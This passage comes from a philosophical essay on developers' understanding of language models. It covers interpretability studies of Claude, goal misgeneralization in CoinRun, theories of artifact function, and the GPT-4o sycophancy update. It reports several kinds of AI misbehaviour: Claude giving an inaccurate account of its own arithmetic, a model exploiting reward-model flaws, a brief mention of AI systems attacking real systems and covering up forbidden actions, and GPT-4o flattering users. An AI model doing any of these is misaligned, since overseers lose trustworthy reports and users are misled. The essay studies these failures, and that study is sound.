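One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favor the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude identified the state as a step toward the answer. But the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that Claude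 had partly memorized the connection.

### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers also asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. To find out what each relevant feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when the feature was active. The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorized table gives a sum ending in 5.

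The two paths together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the rough path's estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the rough path can be off by a few. This method doesn't require carrying a 1. Children carry at school because they work out the tens digit separately, from the 3 and the 5, and would otherwise get 8.

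The researchers then asked Claude how it got its answer. Claude wrote that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. Claude's explanation was right about adding 6 and 9, which both methods require, and wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition in a different way. A developer therefore can't learn how a model works just by asking it.

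The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts without arithmetic problems. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The 6-and-9 feature also helped Claude predict, in a table of astronomical observations, when a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end. An engineer who knew everything about how Anthropic trained Claude would have had little reason to expect one feature to be useful in all these contexts.

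Lindsey and colleagues cite two other groups who described addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of separate rules of thumb, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the clock method from the small addition network. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups studied other models and a large model can use several methods at once.

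### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the model they understood, since they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight. They write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of Claude's mechanisms.

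A failure to find something is also hard to interpret. Before Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and when researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". They took this as evidence of planning but found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may plan only some of its rhymes, or the replacement model may lack features for the other planned words.

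The method also leaves out part of the computation, because it copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. In a French prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", the idea of an opposite seemed to act by changing those patterns, a crucial step that the graph could not show.

Intervention tests have their own weaknesses. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to make the inserted features six times as active as normal. The way they intervene also guarantees that some changes inside the model match the graph, so they rely mostly on changes in what Claude writes.

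A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), tests this type of replacement model on a small logical network with a known mechanism. The replacement gave the right outputs but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for having too many active features encouraged this. This kind of error hides intermediate steps, so it gives no reason to doubt that Claude went through Texas. It does cast doubt on the direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the replacement model could have introduced.

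### Maker's knowledge from Hobbes to Floridi

The idea that people have a special understanding of what they make, which philosophers call maker's knowledge, is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in the dedication to his *Six Lessons to the Professors of the Mathematics* (1656). He held that people can prove truths about a subject if they can construct it themselves, because they only have to deduce the consequences of what they did. His examples were geometry, because people draw the figures, and political philosophy, because people make the state. He thought nobody knows how natural bodies are constructed, so people can only reason from their effects to possible causes.

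The one-weight network meets Hobbes's condition, since anyone who knows the rule and the starting value can deduce every later value. In a sense, a large network meets it too, because a computer calculates its billions of weights from the instructions it receives. But someone could calculate all the weights without learning that they contain a table for adding last digits. To find the table, Lindsey and colleagues had to start with what Claude does and work back to possible causes, which is how Hobbes thought people had to study nature.

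The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico made the best-known statement of the idea in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710). He wrote that the true and the made are convertible, meaning each implies the other. For Vico, knowing something fully means grasping how it comes about by putting its elements together. God therefore knows nature, and people know mathematics because they create its points and lines by definition. By this standard, Anthropic's engineers know the architecture and the training program, but they don't know the two paths for addition, because nobody designed those paths.

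In his later *New Science*, Vico applied the principle to history, arguing that people made the civil world and can therefore find its principles in their own minds. He also thought they had made much of it unintentionally, as when people who meant only to satisfy their lust founded marriage and the family. Vico attributed such results to providence, but they resemble Vogel's artifacts, which always contain more than their makers intended. On this view, people can understand what they made without a plan, because minds like their own produced it.

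Examining our own thinking could help us understand Claude, which learned from human writing, but the addition example shows why this is unreliable. A person who examined how they add 36 and 59 would probably think of carrying the 1. Claude also said it carried the 1, but it had used a different method.

Fred Dretske defended a more limited principle in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (1994). He considered the ability to make something necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how it works. Someone who lacks the money or skill to build a thing can still understand it, as long as they know how one is put together. Dretske's son once assembled a television from a kit by following the manual, but he learned almost nothing about how television works because he didn't understand the parts.

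Training a network is like assembling a television from a kit, except that nobody has the understanding that the television's designers had. Dretske's principle is more useful as a test of whether researchers have understood a mechanism. They pass it for modular addition, since people can write a network that adds on a circle, but not yet for Claude's addition. The replacement model doesn't count as making such a mechanism, because gradient descent produced that model too.

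Luciano Floridi tries to define this kind of knowledge in *What a Maker's Knowledge Could Be* (2018). In his example, Alice knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she put two spoonfuls of sugar in it. She doesn't need to taste it, and being told that it is sweet would give her no new information. This kind of knowledge requires that she know the fact because she brought it about. The K2 Team knows in this way that its largest model has 61 layers. But the engineers who trained Claude also caused it to add numbers by two paths, and they learned something new when their colleagues told them. Causing a fact is therefore not enough, and Alice also understood that adding sugar would make the coffee sweet.

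Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, connects maker's knowledge with experimental control in *Toward an Epistemology of Intervention* (2022). His main example is optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a gene that makes them respond to light, so that a flash can switch them on or off. He treats the ability to control a mechanism as a form of knowledge in itself, and considers what makes one method better than another, such as how precisely it affects its target.

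Lindsey and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. They could change the model's output from Austin to Sacramento by replacing one group of features, and from 1995 to 1998 by replacing another. But they gained this control by experimenting on the finished model, which required access to its weights but no role in training it.

### Whether makers know what kind of thing they made

Amie Thomasson holds that a maker must have a substantive concept of the thing being made. In *Artifacts and Human Concepts* (2007), she argues from this that makers cannot be completely wrong about the nature of an artifact kind, because their concept determines which features matter for belonging to it. If she is right, nobody could discover that chair makers have always been wrong about what a chair is, in the way an explorer can discover that everyone was wrong about what whales are. Makers can still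 be wrong about other things, such as why a chair's wood creaks.

Hilary Kornblith rejects this privilege in *How to Refer to Artifacts*, published in the same volume. He thinks words for artifacts can work like words for natural kinds, so people can refer to a kind of artifact, and even make examples of it, while being badly mistaken about what its members have in common. For example, a workshop might copy a foreign device part by part without knowing what it is for. Thomasson could reply that the workshop is relying on the concept of the original makers, who did know. That answers this example but leaves open whether the first makers of a thing can be wrong about it.

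Developers of language models had a clear concept of a program that gives probabilities for the next token, and their programs fit it. They later found that such programs could pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Kornblith could say that the developers had misunderstood what kind of thing they were making. Thomasson could say that they knew what a language model was and then discovered what some language models can do. Her answer seems slightly better, since the original definition still picks out the same programs, but the dispute doesn't affect the case of Claude's addition. Even if makers know what it takes to be a language model, they don't thereby know how a particular one adds. On Thomasson's account, the two paths, like the sentiment unit, belong to no artifact kind, so no maker has privileged knowledge of them.

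### Recipe, steering, regularities and mechanism

It is easier to say whether developers understand their models if we separate four things they may know: how to train the model, how to steer the result, what general regularities training follows, and which particular mechanisms operate inside the trained model.

The laboratory that builds a model knows the recipe for training it best, but mainly as a record it can consult and run again, because no person has read the trillions of tokens of data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and that engineers can record every number during training. In their view, the process is hard to understand because it is complex.

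Laboratories are good at steering models, which means getting the results they want, but they can do this without understanding the mechanism. This was the case with one model that Lindsey and colleagues examined. Other researchers at Anthropic had deliberately trained it to please a flawed reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate." It also catered to flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. For example, when asked for a poem, it added a second poem about the task roughly 85 percent of the time.

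The people who created this model knew exactly what was wrong with it, but the way it worked still surprised the researchers. The features for its flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whereas the researchers had expected them to be active only when a flaw was relevant. Part of the model's preference for chocolate didn't depend on these features, because ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, also promoted chocolate directly.

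Steering also fails in more serious ways. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Developers also know some general regularities, which hold across many networks. A practical example concerns the step size in gradient descent, which is expensive to choose by trial and error on a large model. Under the standard setup, the best step size shrinks as layers get wider. Theorists worked out how to separate the effect of width:

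η = η₀ × width^c

Here η is the step size and η₀ a base value that does not depend on the width. The theory supplies the exponent c. If c is −1, a layer four times as wide needs a step a quarter as large. Engineers can therefore find η₀ on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues add that the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well on real ones.

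Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, which suggests that the data determine much of what networks learn. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody knows how widely such similarities hold, and that the answer depends partly on how researchers measure them. They also say that current training methods come largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

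Developers know least about particular mechanisms, such as the two paths for addition. They can't deduce these mechanisms from the training recipe, and they can steer a model successfully or forecast its loss accurately without discovering them. Nearly everything known about the mechanisms comes from examining trained networks.

### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Amodei writes that the lack of understanding of AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." But people also used many older technologies long before anyone understood how they worked.

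Brewers made beer for thousands of years before scientists established in the nineteenth century that living yeast ferments it. They knew that foam or sediment from one batch would start the next, and they could make the beer stronger or weaker. Smiths could likewise harden steel before scientists could explain why it hardens.

Aspirin is a closer parallel. Chemists at Bayer produced it in pure form in 1897 and knew how its atoms were arranged. The company began selling it in 1899, but it was not until 1971 that the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. For over seventy years, manufacturers knew aspirin's complete chemical structure but not how it worked, much as developers today have every weight of a language model without knowing how it works.

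| Product | Recipe | Steering | General regularities | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer before the nineteenth century | Known | Good | Rules of thumb | Unknown |
| Steel before microscopes | Known | Good | Rules of thumb | Unknown |
| Aspirin, 1899 to 1971 | Known exactly | By dose | Effects seen in patients | Unknown |
| Steam engines before thermodynamics | Known | Good | No theory of the limits on efficiency | Largely known |
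| Language models in 2026 | Known exactly to the developer | Good, with serious failures | Good for average performance | Known in small part |

Steam engines are not a precedent for the ignorance that worries Amodei. Simon and colleagues are right that the technology came before its theory, since engineers built good engines before thermodynamics explained what limits their efficiency. But those engineers understood the mechanism and could say what the piston, valves and condenser each did.

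Amodei's claim is false as he states it, but a narrower one is more plausible. No earlier product seems to have combined complete access to every part with so many unexplained mechanisms for so many different tasks. The unexplained processes behind beer and aspirin took place mostly in yeast cells and human bodies, which nobody had made. A trained network contains its whole mechanism, and people produced all of it. Steel is a better precedent in this respect, but a blade has only one main job.

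People who used older technologies without understanding them also had long experience with the same product, which AI developers mostly lack. Aspirin sold in 1970 contained the same molecule as aspirin sold in 1899. Experience with one language model is a less reliable guide to the next, which may replace it within months and may have new abilities. Even for a familiar product, the mechanism is worth knowing. Vane's discovery explained a side effect of aspirin as well as its benefits, because prostaglandins help protect the stomach lining.

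### The state of the research in December 2026

In 2025, Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive before the model caused harm.

Since then, two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition network, announced the change with seven colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work directly on safety problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and explain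 how the parts interact. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with the failure of the old program, though he acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. This may become less useful because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The company also needs to explain incidents after they happen, which often requires knowing what led a model to act as it did.

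One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they want to study to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy to recover the numbers from that description. The second copy can succeed only if the description preserves information about the numbers. The researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this.

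This training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. These descriptions also differ from attribution graphs. They can show that a model has registered something without explaining how it did so or what it will do as a result. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but not yet as its main protection.

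Some researchers are more hopeful about explaining mechanisms. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on early studies of image networks and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on interpreting neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he returns to a well-known image network whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no understandable neurons. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help networks learn, and the gain in interpretability was accidental.

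Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the units he examined in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons. He thinks many jobs that seem unrelated arose through gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

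If this is right, the replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues built may have been unnecessary. But Cammarata calls the figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to explain how thousands of them produce an answer. The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, partly addresses these concerns by testing whether descriptions of neurons can predict when they will fire and by comparing neurons with randomly chosen directions.

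Simon and colleagues expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, and think it will describe training through simple laws, as physics describes a gas without following every molecule. The early results they list include exact solutions for how simplified networks train and the rules for step size. They expect the theory to complement interpretability, which they compare to biology. They say it would leave out most details. Even a complete version might therefore predict how well a model adds without revealing that the model uses one path for the sum's approximate size and another for its last digit.

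Chinese companies trained Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, the much larger model in which Cammarata reports similar results. They released the weights of both, which let outsiders such as Goodfire study the models neuron by neuron. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so only Anthropic and those it gives access can study Claude this way.

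## An agent that ran past the coin

Someone who knows exactly how a network produces its outputs still needs a standard to judge whether it is working properly. For a part of the body, many philosophers take this standard from the part's history. On their view, hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. A trained network also has a history, which its developers can record step by step. But in a well-known video game experiment, that history fits two accounts of what the network was for.

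### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents, here neural networks that take the screen image as input and choose the character's moves. Only touching the coin earned points. It earned 10 and ended the level. A program generated many different levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few. But in every level, the coin lay at the right end, next to a wall.

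The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, which makes success rates hard to interpret. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the displaced coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was less likely to die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

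Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions and earns little reward, but it behaves as if it were pursuing some other reward. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One treats it as an agent heading for a goal, and the other as a device that follows some pattern of moves without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

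P(path | agent) > P(path | device)

They checked this definition on a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9 percent that a path leading to the goal's old position came from an agent with a goal, and about 7 percent for a path that got stuck when the starting point moved. The calculation is impractical for large environments, but it clarifies what the researchers mean by a goal, which they infer from what an agent does now. A theory of function based on history would instead look at why the agent came to do it.

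### Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels

The agents could not learn that the coin mattered more than the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end during training. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of just 2 percent made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the tests, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 percent of each level could find coins anywhere.

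A little variety in training doesn't always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a larger area around the corner during training, the agents still relied on its usual location until the area was quite large.

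In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they found that it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training favored shape over color, and the researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

Two parts of the same CoinRun agent had learned different things. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to judge the actor's moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before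 the wall, but the actor kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to expect reward beside a wall.

Language models can generalize in a similar way. One example from 2025 is the Anthropic model that recommended chocolate in soup to score well with a flawed reward model. Training could have taught it either to exploit the particular flaws that earned it rewards or to do whatever the reward model was likely to favor. It also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned the second. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly distinguished between two possible goals. The developers deliberately gave this model a bad reward, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct.

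### Functions from selection and from makers

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample that Wright later accepted. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip continues because it lets the current through, but letting the current through is not its function.

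Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by requiring selection. On their accounts, a part's function is the effect that led selection to favor earlier parts of the same type. A heart makes a noise as it pumps blood, but the noise did not help animals survive, so it isn't a function. These "selected-effect" functions allow for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete the hormone melatonin is still supposed to secrete it, because selection favored earlier pineal glands for doing so. Some philosophers count only recent selection, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. On this view, further training could give a network new functions and remove old ones.

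A new invention is a problem for this theory because it has no history of selection. Millikan's solution is the derived function, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. She holds that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and that an object made to fulfill the intention inherits this function. On this view, the first zipper had the function of fastening clothes before anyone had copied it. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff defends derived functions against Justin Garson's complaint that they are ad hoc. Garson objects that Millikan denies direct functions to things that don't reproduce, then gives them lesser functions in another way.

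A derived function is only as definite as the intention behind it. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the game's makers describe the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level." They don't specify what an agent should do if the coin is somewhere else, which never happened in their game. Langosco and colleagues name the coin as the intended objective, but they also trained their agents to demonstrate a kind of failure, and the agent that ran past the coin served that purpose.

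*The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, by Boge, describes a case from particle physics in which direct and derived functions also differ. Physicists trained networks to compress and rebuild images of ordinary particle jets, which are sprays of particles from a decay. They hoped the networks would be bad at rebuilding unusual jets and so draw attention to unknown physics. This seemed to work until Finke and colleagues swapped the ordinary and unusual images in 2021. The networks could no longer find the anomalies, because the jets originally treated as unusual were just more complex images, and a network trained on those could rebuild the simpler ones too.

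Training in this case rewarded only accurate rebuilding, so rebuilding was the networks' selected-effect function, and they performed it well. Detecting anomalies was only a derived function, which came from the physicists' intention. In CoinRun, by contrast, training rewarded the very thing the researchers named as their objective.

### Flies or small dark things

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask what makes something a stop-sign detector. If every red octagon in the training photographs was a stop sign, a network that detects stop signs and one that detects red octagons would give the same results on those photographs. A network's purpose might determine which it detects, but that purpose could come from its makers, its training or its users. Cappelen and Dever start from theories of human meaning and remove whatever applies only to humans. One such theory, teleosemantics,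 holds that what an internal state represents depends on its function.

An old problem for teleosemantics concerns frogs. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at such things, including lead pellets. Suppose that where frogs evolved, all such things were flies. Are the cells for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things? Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle this, because a frog that caught one always caught the other. He considered this a serious objection to teleosemantics. Daniel Dennett agreed that nothing settles the question but did not think this was a problem.

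On Millikan's view, what the signal is about depends on what its users need. The parts of the frog that catch and digest prey benefited from the signal only when it led to food, so the signal is about food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander instead considers what the detector can respond to. Its cells respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so in her view they correctly detect the pellet as a small, dark, moving thing, even though it isn't food.

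The last column extends these answers to CoinRun:

| Philosopher | A frog snaps at a pellet | An agent runs past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Selection can't settle whether this is a mistake | Training can't settle it either |
| Dennett | No further fact settles it, and none needs to | The same |
| Millikan | A mistake, because frogs needed food | A failure, because only the coin brought a reward |
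| Neander | Correct detection of a small dark thing | The critic correctly detects the end of the level, but the agent gets no reward |

Fodor's argument is weaker for CoinRun than for the frog. Two things can always occur together even if only one of them causes the result. In Elliott Sober's example, a toy sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls are also the only green ones, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for being small. People wrote CoinRun's reward rule, and anyone can read it. An agent would have earned 10 points for touching the coin anywhere in a level and nothing for reaching an empty end. Training therefore selected the agent for reaching the coin.

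But the coin and the end of the level are only partly rival answers, because reaching the end led to the coin. Moving right took the character to the end, where it touched the coin and received the reward. Similarly, a heart's beating moves blood, which delivers oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. Selection favored each effect in such a chain. The function of the agent's tendency to move right was to reach the coin by reaching the end. Millikan and Neander emphasize different steps in the chain.

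It is harder to say whether the agent malfunctioned when it ran past the coin. None of its parts had broken or changed. A healthy frog that snaps at pellets in a laboratory isn't defective, and Millikan holds that a thing performs its function in the normal way only under conditions like those in which earlier things of its kind succeeded. For the agent, those conditions included a coin at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent failed to do what training had selected it for, but its history gives little reason to call it defective. It malfunctioned only by a standard that also covers those levels, which came from the researchers' intention that it collect coins anywhere.

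A developer also can't predict how an agent will behave just by knowing its function. The original agents and those that trained with 2 percent of the coins displaced had the same reward rule. On Millikan's approach, both had the function of reaching the coin, but they behaved quite differently. Neander's approach is better for predicting behavior because it depends on what the parts respond to, but a developer can apply it only after examining the network.

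A theory based on history also has an awkward consequence for things without a history. Cappelen and Dever point out that if natural selection did not produce a creature, teleosemantics implies that its states have no functions and so represent nothing, which they call arguably a bad result. Similarly, if random numbers happened to match the weights of the CoinRun agent, the new network would also run past coins, but nothing in its past would make that a failure. This may be acceptable for functions, since people can always give the network a purpose by using it, but it is harder to accept that the two networks differ in what they represent when they work in exactly the same way.

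### Selection without a population

These verdicts assume that training counts as selection. Natural selection requires a population in which some organisms leave more descendants than others, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines a function as an activity that caused a trait to persist or reproduce better than others in a population, whose members must affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. He doesn't require the trait to be copied, so a connection between brain cells can have a function because it persisted while competing connections disappeared.

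The patterns inside a single network might form a population in this sense, though the network itself does not. The frequencies inside each neuron of the modular addition networks are one candidate. If the growth of the strongest frequency held the others back, they would come close to meeting Garson's condition. But not every mechanism in a large model necessarily arose from such competition, so under his theory, perhaps only some mechanisms have functions.

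Another objection is that evolution depends on random mutations, while gradient descent changes weights in a calculated direction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection but considers this difference from natural selection crucial. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) replies that variation isn't fully random in selective breeding either, because breeders influence how the offspring vary. Whitelam and colleagues also proved that random changes can, on average, follow the same path as gradient descent. Randomness therefore doesn't seem essential to selection. A selected-effect function requires that a mechanism be there because of what it did.

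Gradient descent meets this condition somewhat indirectly. It updates each weight using an estimate of how the change will affect the loss, so the new value has not yet helped to reduce it. But later steps strengthen or weaken a mechanism according to what it already contributes. So over a whole training run, mechanisms become established largely because of their effects, even though networks don't compete with each other.

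CoinRun fits the theories better than next-token prediction does, because reinforcement learning resembles the way animals learn from rewards. Fred Dretske argued in the 1980s that such learning could give an animal's internal states functions during its lifetime, and David Papineau also counted learning as a source of functions. Someone who accepts this for animals has little reason to reject it for the agent, unless they think only living things can have functions of this kind.

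### Functions that language models acquire

A further question is whether training gives a language model functions that concern anything besides text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of a model that has only processed text can be about things in the world, such as uranium. They require that a state carry information about the thing and have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information.

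They think that text can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote it had dealt with the world. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A random network might also carry some information about a word, but it would fail the second condition.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions such as giving accurate answers. Success at prediction depends only on text. But developers often continue training with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, and training makes highly ranked answers more likely. Whether an answer is true depends on the world. If a state persists through this training because it carries information that leads to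 true answers, carrying that information becomes its function.

In a later summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the pieces' positions, because these help it predict the next move. Researchers have found such states in models and shown that these states affect the output.

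Training on human feedback has the same problem as training on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end. People rank answers highly when they believe them, so as long as their beliefs are correct, a state that tracks the truth earns the same reward as one that tracks what people will accept. Reading the reward rule helps less here than in CoinRun, because the truth affects the reward only through a person's judgment. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that truth and acceptance are steps in one chain, since people often accept an answer because it is true. That is reasonable where people can check the answers, but where they can't, the training history gives much weaker support to the claim that a state is for tracking the truth.

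Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents, because a model can track features that matter in training but don't match human concepts. If so, we can't assume that every state represents something people have a word for. The CoinRun critic is a modest example, since it valued places beside a wall at the end of a level, a category the game's players would not have needed.

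### Combining intention with reproduction

Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, argues that neither intention nor history is enough to explain what artifacts are for. On his account, an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if it meets two conditions:

- people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had this effect
- someone with control over the thing designs it, produces it or intends to use it for this effect

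An effect that meets only one condition is still a function, but a marginal one. Driving nails meets both conditions for a hammer. Warding off the evil eye meets only the second for an amulet, since no amulet has ever done it. A totem pole may strengthen a group's unity, and people may keep making totem poles for that reason without realizing it, in which case this effect meets only the first. Blocking the wind meets neither for a rock that happens to do it. Artiga requires control because otherwise someone could give the Eiffel Tower the function of a bird's nest just by deciding that it had that function.

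This theory doesn't require competition between variants. Artiga points out that an umbrella would have the same function if it were the only model ever sold. So it doesn't matter that gradient descent adjusts only one network. But reproduction means making more things of the same type, and a training step doesn't do that. A network is reproduced when people copy its finished weights or train more networks like it.

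Other researchers have trained more CoinRun agents partly because these agents run past the coin, and they wanted them to do so. Under the theory, running past the coin is therefore a function of such an agent as a research specimen, and arguably a paradigm one. If a company sold copies of the same agent because it was good at collecting coins, collecting coins would be a paradigm function of those copies. Agents with identical weights could thus have different functions, depending on why people use them. Similarly, a laboratory may keep a faulty thermometer to teach students about errors. An agent's training history is therefore only part of what determines its function.

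On Artiga's theory, mechanisms that nobody planned can also have functions. The engineers behind OpenAI's sparse model did not plan its two quotation neurons. If people copied the model partly because it closed quotations correctly, closing them would be a marginal function of those neurons, like the totem pole's effect on the group. The same reasoning applies to less welcome effects, such as flattery. A company that keeps whichever version of a model its users like best may be reproducing that version partly because it flatters them, even if nobody at the company intends this.

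## The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT, partly because people who had tried it liked it. Four days later, the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered users. Training had made the model more likely to produce the kind of answers that earned high ratings, and no part of it had broken, so whether it malfunctioned depends on who decides what it is supposed to do.

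### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short announcement of April 29, described the withdrawn version as overly flattering or agreeable, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had trained and tested the model.

To make an update, OpenAI starts with a network that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals together determine each answer's score. When choosing these signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written guidelines, and whether users like them.

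The April update combined changes involving user feedback, fresher data, and ChatGPT's memory of users' earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

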